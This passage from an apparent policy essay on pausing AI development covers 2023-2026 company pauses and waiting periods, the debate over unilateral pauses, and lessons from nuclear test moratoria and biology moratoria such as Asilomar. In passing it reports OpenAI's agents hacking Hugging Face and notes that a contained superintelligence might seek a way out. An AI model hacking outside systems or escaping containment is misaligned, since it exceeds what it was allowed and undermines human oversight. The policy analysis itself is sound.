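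The location matters because, if the project broke up, whoever controlled the site would have the computers and the trained models, while the other members would have only their scientists' knowledge. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. CERN can sit on the border between France and Switzerland because neither country has much reason to seize a collider. A small host could not defend the world's most advanced AI against a great power, and a powerful host could keep it for itself.

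## Short pauses with a stated purpose, from the 2023 open letter to the company delays of 2026

No government has agreed to a joint laboratory or any of the other long plans. Campaigners and companies have more experience with short pauses, which have a set length, a stated task, or both. These are easier to judge than a decades-long halt because the deadline soon passes and anyone can check what was done in the time.

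### Six months in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large amounts of compute and decide who is liable for harm. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly.

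More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory adopted the pause and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI never accepted the letter's terms. In May, Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new AI company in July.

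Some of what the pause was supposed to produce happened without it. By the end of 2023, Britain had founded an institute to test advanced models, and the US president had ordered developers to report their largest training runs (the next president revoked the order in 2025). In 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But each company wrote its own, and there was still no shared standard that could show a system to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT's success would have drawn governments' attention anyway.

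Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. Karnofsky, as described earlier, thought at the time that people could learn a great deal from those models.

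Amodei's objection also does not apply to half of the letter's plan, because governments did not need stronger models to set up regulators or draft liability rules. One participant in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would be useful only for building institutions that kept reducing the risk after it ended. The tasks in the letter fit that purpose fairly well. Most of them did not require a pause, though, so the laboratories could support better regulation and keep training.

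### What the companies promised in September 2026

Amodei now thinks the time would be well spent. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into alignment, and believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and because OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, as described earlier.

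Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

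Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made new commitments that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In July, OpenAI had already responded to the AI workers' letter, which said that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). In its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI accepted that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future".

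Anthropic's September commitment made later promises easier to check, because evaluators inside a company can see whether it has stopped a training run, but the commitment did not slow anything down by itself. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, about three and a half years after the open letter asked for independent oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry.

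### Anthropic's six-week delay

That second essay, published on 30 November 2026, also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

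This pause has a minimum length and a task, but the test for ending it is less clear. The announcement describes the new standard only as higher than the one Anthropic met at the time, which gives outsiders little to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they reported on it.

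Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, estimates a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

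Postponing a training run by six weeks can set Anthropic back by far less than six weeks because its research continues. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with help from their current models. If the next model would make research 7% faster than the current one does, Anthropic would lose about 7% of 42 days' work, or 3 days, by going without it for that long. The 7% is invented, but the loss does depend on how much better the next model would have been. Researchers can also use anything they discover in the meantime in the postponed run, which may then produce a better model than a run in November would have.

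The estimate measures when dangerous AI arrives, but the delay is meant to improve security. If Anthropic needs six weeks to secure its computers, waiting means the new model's weights are better protected as soon as training begins. That could be well worth the wait even if the date of superintelligence hardly moves. But a six-week delay would not give alignment researchers the extra year or two that Amodei wants for them.

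### Waiting before a new model does research

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to make future models more capable. This wait acts directly on the research, and Amodei calls it an experiment. He would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency extend the wait substantially.

Lifland expects more from this than from the six-week delay, provided that Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is speeding up AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence ("ASI").

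| Wait for every new frontier model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but the pattern makes sense. When a company postpones a single training run, it goes without a slightly better assistant for six weeks. If every model has to wait, the company loses some help each time, and the loss grows as AI does more of the work of building its successor. The gain is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than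 the new one.

The result of 126 days is a problem for Amodei's hopes, since it is about a third of a year. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, each model would have to wait about six months to gain one year.

A rule like this also has to define when the waiting period starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For a fixed number of days afterward, they could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to deal with a harmful one. Alternatively, the wait could last until the model met some condition. A fixed period is easier to enforce, but it may end before the testers have learned what they need to know.

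### Should one company stop first?

The 2026 delays were small partly because Anthropic does not want to fall behind. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Some critics think Anthropic should stop now. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who had introduced Plan A to the public, had a long argument about this with people who had expected him to be on their side.

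Alexander opposes what he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition. By that definition, supporters think companies worried about AI should stop and their employees should quit, whether or not anyone else does, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". They also think countries should restrict AI even if their rivals keep racing.

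A global pause is still Alexander's first choice. His dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of an opponent who keeps treating a proposed joint pause with China as a proposal for America to stop alone. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so he wants a fallback in which companies that take alignment seriously build up a lead, agree to pause together when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. If those companies stop now, they will have no lead to use later. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, agrees that the trailing companies would catch up, and expects everyone to take more risks after that.

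The fallback requires each company to judge that it is one of the responsible ones. Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this gives everyone who thinks they are the good side a reason to accelerate. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's plan and openly nationalist plans for winning the race. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts that the responsible companies might fail to agree on a pause.

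Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander is attacking a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

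Irving's company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition with competitors. It could work out a stricter shared definition with them later.

### What a rule for resuming adds

A rule for when to resume limits how much a pausing company can lose. If it leads by three months and resumes after six weeks, it should still be ahead, and it will still have its research teams. A company that stopped for good would lose the same lead within three months. Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for what to do if the race continues, so his objection is much weaker against a company that has such a plan.

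The rule also changes the choice that rivals face. A rival can simply overtake a company that pauses unconditionally, but if the company will resume unless others join, the rival has to choose between a race and a joint pause. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a rival that takes the danger seriously would choose the joint pause. One that thinks the danger is imaginary would keep racing, and the first company would have lost part of its lead finding that out.

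The best remaining argument for Alexander's side is that six weeks used for a pause now won't be available later, when the models will be more dangerous and researchers could learn more from them. Irving's plan is worth giving up those weeks if there is a reasonable chance that others will follow, because a joint pause could last much longer than any one company's lead.

Companies could avoid that disadvantage by promising to pause only if their competitors do. Irving doubts that such promises are easier to get. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses first would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to resume, since a competitor might postpone one large training run and keep doing everything else. But when the evidence is unclear, companies that have only made conditional promises keep racing,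 while a company that has already stopped stays stopped until it decides otherwise. To keep that decision honest, the company could announce in advance what would count as joining the pause and when it would check.

Lifland recommends a similar sequence for the whole United States. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

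### From one company to every country

The AI Futures Project's estimate for the six-week delay supports restricting research as well as training, as the MIRI draft does. Irving's narrower version, which stops only frontier training, would have the same weakness as Anthropic's delay. But the estimate should not be applied to a pause lasting decades. In ten years a company would miss many generations of models, rather than the small improvement it misses in six weeks, and research would fall much further behind.

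Company pauses can also show whether capabilities researchers are useful in alignment work. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a reader of Amodei's essay noted that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment. Their output over the next year should give some idea of how useful they are there. This matters for any plan that expects a halt to free up talent.

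But no pause has yet bound a rival. Anthropic alone decided when its delay would begin, what it covered and when it would end. No Chinese inspector had to confirm it, and no competitor could veto the restart. Anthropic's experience therefore cannot show whether governments would keep to a halt, catch cheaters or agree that a safety case was good enough. It is also weak evidence of how long a global halt would last, because the main pressure to end Anthropic's delay comes from competitors who are still training, and an effective global halt would stop them too.

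## How nuclear test moratoria ended

Governments have more experience than companies at pausing together. The nuclear powers have twice suspended their weapons tests at the same time. The first pause began in November 1958 and collapsed in September 1961. The second began in the early 1990s, and neither the United States nor Russia has openly tested a nuclear weapon since.

### A pause without an agreement

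In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their bombs in the open air, and the radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

The Soviet Union stopped testing first, on 31 March 1958. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told China's premier in a *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958) that the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound by the halt if the United States and Britain kept testing. President Eisenhower complained in a *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the halt came straight after an unusually intense series of Soviet tests and just before a planned American one. The Americans and the British went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed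 its own in the autumn. But the halt had put the US government under great political pressure, and scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect tests.

Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), issued the day after the meeting ended, offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty. Under that treaty, the United States would renew the suspension each year if inspections were working and wider arms control was making progress. The suspension would have lapsed if either condition failed, whereas most proposals for an AI halt keep the ban until somebody meets the conditions for lifting it.

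All three countries hurried to finish tests before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterwards. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said these tests released the United States from its offer, but he continued the American suspension for the time being.

In August 1959 the Americans and the British extended their test suspensions to the end of the year. The Soviet Union responded by promising not to test unless the Western powers did, according to *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. On 29 December, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American commitment would expire. The United States considered itself free to resume testing, but it would announce any resumption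 first, and its laboratories would keep developing weapons.

From January 1960, the United States had promised only to give notice before resuming tests, and the Soviet Union had promised only not to resume first. The pause lasted another twenty months, probably because neither government wanted the blame for ending it. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret American intelligence estimate later published by the State Department, suggests that in early 1961 Soviet leaders expected the United States to resume testing first, which would free them to test too.

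### Why the talks produced no treaty

The scientists in Geneva had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, from December 1959, records that they had judged underground monitoring largely from one explosion. New American data then suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Burr and Montford note that the new finding turned out to be wrong, but by then it had set back the talks.

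The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and its standard request became about 20 visits a year. The Soviet Union first demanded a veto over inspections and later offered about three a year. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason for the same worry Carlsmith raises, that examiners could learn too much.

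In the spring of 1960 the two sides agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a period still to be settled. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit that might have completed the deal failed.

France took no part in the talks and had always said the pause did not bind it. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested four by April 1961. Papers Past's *A-Test by France* reports that Moscow Radio called the fourth "a blow" to the talks, though the Soviet negotiator in Geneva did not mention it. The French tests gave the Soviets a grievance, but they had stronger reasons to resume testing.

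### What the Soviet Union prepared during the pause

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn, according to Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to the politicians. A crisis over Berlin was building, and Khrushchev wanted to look tough to the new American president, John F. Kennedy. His military also wanted to test new warheads, especially for missile defense.

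The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, officially 50 megatons (equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT). In a 1962 White House speech, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, Kennedy said the Soviets had been secretly preparing "for many months".

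Later evidence partly supports him. Drawing on Russian publications, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that during the pause the Soviet Union built a large area on this Arctic archipelago for atmospheric tests of around 100 megatons. It also began digging tunnels there in 1960. The tunnels are weaker evidence of bad faith, because they would have been just as useful under a treaty that banned only atmospheric tests.

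Scientists designed and built the giant bomb within four months of the July meeting, using a casing left over from an abandoned 1956 project. The American intelligence estimate described the work at the test sites as "contingent", and its guess was that Khrushchev decided in late July, a few weeks later than he actually did. The Soviet Union most likely spent much of the pause preparing in case it wanted to test, and decided to do so in the last two or three months.

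The United States had prepared too, but less. It had some small underground tests ready and began them in mid-September, but it needed until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy argued that a free society cannot keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never take place, or keep laboratories on standby in case another country breaks its word. An AI halt could have the same weakness. If it collapsed, the government that had best preserved its engineering teams and data centers would start with an advantage, so each side would have a reason to prepare for that.

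The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as all three nuclear powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the pause. On Novaya Zemlya, atmospheric tests released 219 megatons in those two years, compared with 21 in 1957 and 1958. The Berlin crisis explains some of this increase. But according to the intelligence estimate, the Soviets' technical reasons for testing had also grown as the pause went on, which is the kind of overhang that critics of an AI halt expect.

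### The partial ban of 1963

Kennedy promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium". After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted a treaty, and the gap over inspections had narrowed. The Americans would consider five or six a year, and Khrushchev two or three. They still could not agree, so they gave up on banning the tests that inspectors would have had to check for.

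The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Underground tests remained legal and became routine. The treaty ended most of the fallout, though France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing normal.

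AI negotiators could reach a similar compromise. A treaty that banned large training runs but allowed algorithmic research would be easier to agree on, and much of the effort would then move into that research.

### A second pause, with a deadline

In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing unilaterally. The United States did not join him, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. He tried again in October 1991, with a one-year moratorium. This time the US Congress responded, with a law that President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. It set out a timetable:

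- The United States would not test for nine months.
- It could then carry out up to 15 tests before the end of September 1996, mainly to make its warheads safer.
- After that date it could not test at all unless another country did.
- The president had to give Congress a plan for achieving a worldwide ban by the same date.

This was much closer to an exit plan than anything the two sides had in 1958. Negotiators were supposed to finish a treaty by a set date during the pause. The 15 permitted tests gave the weapons laboratories time to adjust, although President Clinton decided in 1993 not to conduct them.

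China and France took longer to stop. China kept testing until July 1996. France had paused in 1992 but carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect data for computer simulations. These tests set off protests around the world, but a diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm* thought France had made a test ban treaty easier to conclude, because other governments now knew where it stood. Both countries signed the treaty once they had the data they wanted.

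The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It set up a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which record vibrations in the ground, sounds in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive particles. Once the treaty is in force, members will be able to request an inspection. Each inspection will need the approval of 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council, so no single government will have the veto that the Soviet Union once demanded.

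But the treaty has never entered into force. 44 named countries must ratify it first, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. In 1999 the US Senate voted against ratification by 51 to 48. Opponents doubted that the monitoring would detect every violation and that American warheads would stay reliable without tests.

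Negotiators wanted the treaty to bind every country with nuclear potential, but requiring all 44 to ratify it gave each a veto over its entry into force. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10% (0.95⁴⁴). A treaty to halt AI could avoid this by entering into force once the countries with the most computing power had joined, though some countries would be outside it at first.

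India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Under the 1992 law, India's tests lifted the American ban. Presidents since then have chosen to continue the moratorium.

### A substitute for testing

The United States kept thousands of warheads after 1992 and needed to know that they still worked. Plutonium decays, explosives change chemically and plastic parts become brittle. Engineers could previously settle doubts by exploding a warhead in Nevada. In the mid-1990s the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to check the warheads without nuclear explosions.

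Technicians take a sample of warheads apart each year and look for signs of aging. Scientists set off conventional explosives around metals that behave like plutonium and take X-ray images of the result. They use real plutonium in underground "subcritical" experiments, but too little, or too weakly compressed, to sustain a chain reaction. Giant lasers briefly reproduce some of the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding bomb. Researchers put these measurements into computer simulations, which they check against records of more than 1,000 past American tests. The heads of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the country needs to test again.

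The annual report provided a way to end the halt. Clinton said in 1995 that if his officials could no longer vouch for a type of warhead essential to deterrence, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. So far the laboratories have not asked to resume testing. Some results were better than people had feared. In 2006, for example, government scientists concluded that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 85 years.

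The substitute program also helped the halt politically. It gave the laboratories money, new machines and interesting work, so people who might have lobbied for more tests had less reason to. It did not persuade the Senate in 1999, when it was young and critics could call it unproven. Nobody can say whether the moratorium would have lasted without the program, because the Cold War had also ended and few officials were asking for new kinds of warhead.

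### The moratorium since 2023

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. It promised not to test unless the United States did, much as the Soviet Union had promised in 1959.

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, using many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not make his meaning clear. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin still asked Russian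 officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

American officials have also accused China of testing in secret. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity in salt weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, enough to make a one-kiloton explosion look like one of about 14 tons. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the accusations against China.

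By that autumn no major nuclear power had openly resumed explosive testing. But the American and Russian pause depends mainly on each side's reluctance to resume testing first, as it did in 1960, and one ambiguous announcement was enough to prompt talk in Moscow of preparing to test.

### Why the second pause has lasted longer

Inspections explain less of the difference between the two pauses than one might expect. The Soviet Union publicly announced that it was ending the first pause, so inspectors would have had no secret tests to find, although they might have noticed the new test area. The second pause has no compulsory inspections either, because the treaty is not in force. Remote monitoring is much better now, though, and the network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton. The dispute over inspections did weaken the first pause, because it prevented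 a treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty seems to have helped keep governments from testing, even though it has not entered into force. It gave them a common standard, and nearly every country has signed it. A president who wanted to resume testing would have to break openly with that standard, whereas Khrushchev broke only his own promise when he resumed testing in 1961.

Whether a moratorium lasts probably depends most on how much countries could learn from further tests. In 1961 both superpowers still had much to learn about making warheads lighter and defending against missiles. Kennedy said of the data from the last American atmospheric tests, "It can tell us no more without new data." By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union more than 700, and another one would have taught them little. The countries that went on testing were mostly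 those with more to learn. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) warn that if the United States resumed testing, others would follow and catch up. Washington therefore has a selfish reason to keep the moratorium, which is more dependable than goodwill.

In this respect, AI today looks much more like nuclear weapons in 1961. Each new generation of models is more useful than the last, so stopping now would mean giving up obvious gains. The leading country might still prefer a halt that preserved its lead, but its rivals would then have less reason to accept one.

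AI is also harder to monitor. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, while a training run looks from outside like any other heavy use of a data center. The test moratoria also did not restrict the weapons themselves. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, so generals could accept the pause. An AI halt, by contrast, would stop companies from making the next version of their main product.

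Stockpile stewardship does not transfer easily to AI either. It replaced nuclear tests because the aim was to keep old warheads working, but existing AI models keep working without new training. People would instead need a substitute for the benefits of stronger models, such as the specialized tools that Aguirre proposes. A substitute that let researchers learn how to build stronger models without training them would defeat the purpose of the halt.

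The governments that stopped nuclear tests hoped to make the ban permanent, not to find a safe way to resume testing. Their experience is therefore more useful for understanding how a halt breaks down than how to lift one in an orderly way. The closest thing to an approved restart was the 1963 treaty, which moved tests underground. This removed most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and with it much of the pressure to stop testing.

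## How research moratoria in biology ended

Biologists have usually stopped research intending to resume it, so their moratoria are better evidence than the nuclear test bans of how a halt can end. Genetic engineers ended their moratorium after seven months. The US government ended a pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous after three years, and later imposed another. The moratorium on editing the genes of future children has lasted eleven years, and no one is responsible for ending it.

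### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually copied this "recombinant" DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In June 1971 a colleague phoned to warn him that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might infect people, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events. Fredrickson had to write the rules for recombinant DNA research when he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later in the 1970s.

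By 1973 recombinant DNA techniques were so easy that many laboratories would soon be using them. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Other work could continue. The committee admitted that it had hardly any data and was judging potential rather than demonstrated risks.

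Scientists were to wait until they had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew roughly when the pause would be reconsidered. Some scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

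About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, on 24 February 1975. They disagreed for three days. One working group proposed elaborate restrictions, while James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to end the moratorium without them. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted a safeguard called "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Several researchers stayed up late and by morning had designed a safer virus on paper. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and regulators the scientists might face, which made them keener to settle the matter themselves.

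The organizers spent that night writing a statement, and Berg had until noon the next day to get it approved. The participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards and that "the pause is over." Four or five opposed the statement as a whole. The following day, a new NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. At the lowest level, researchers wear laboratory coats and don't eat at the bench. At the highest, they work behind airlocks, shower on the way out and filter the air. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants expected to start with strict standards and loosen them as they learned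 more.

NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with separate containment scales for the laboratory and the organism. At the middle level of biological containment, about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A spill of 10 billion bacteria would leave around 100 survivors, so researchers still needed secure laboratories as well as weakened bacteria.

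At first the guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the later changes. A revision at the end of 1978 eased the rules and created a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. Two scientists proposed making all the rules voluntary, but in 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

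### Why Asilomar worked quickly

The scientists at Asilomar had to decide which experiments could go ahead and with what precautions. They did not try to decide whether genetic engineering would be good for humanity, which they could not have settled in a four-day meeting. The rules also made compromise easier because they required stricter precautions for riskier experiments, so someone who thought an experiment was dangerous could ask for a more secure laboratory instead of a ban.

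The wording of the 1974 letter also mattered, because it allowed research to resume if scientists found good ways to contain the molecules, and biological containment looked like one. Nobody had measured the hazards by February 1975, and Fredrickson points out that the forbidden experiments were the ones that would eventually show how large they were. Scientists didn't learn that the risks were small until after they had resumed the research.

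An AI treaty could offer the same alternative, letting development resume once researchers either understood the danger or could contain it. Plan A partly does this, because it relies on containment during its long pause. But unlike weakened bacteria, a superintelligence might look for a way out.

Ending the moratorium quickly also had political consequences. Berg had chosen the conference guests, nearly all of them experts in the field, and many wanted to do the experiments themselves. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, but the guests never formally discussed it. The argument then moved to town meetings and the courts. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings about research at its universities. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the field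 between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none became law.

Fredrickson had wanted guidelines instead of a statute partly because NIH could revise them more easily. A committee went on to relax the rules several times in four years, which Congress would have been unlikely to do. If negotiators wrote detailed technical limits on AI into a treaty that takes years to amend, they would lose this advantage, but would also make it harder for impatient governments to loosen the limits.

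### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease to learn how natural viruses might evolve. Critics call this gain-of-function research and worry that an altered virus could escape. The research became controversial in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted a year.

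After several accidents at government laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). It also encouraged researchers with existing or private funding to stop. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish within a year, but they took three years and two months.

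The experts had to decide whether the benefits of gain-of-function research justified the risk of causing a pandemic. The NSABB, a federal advisory board on biosecurity, advised on how to study this, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific did the main assessment, *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

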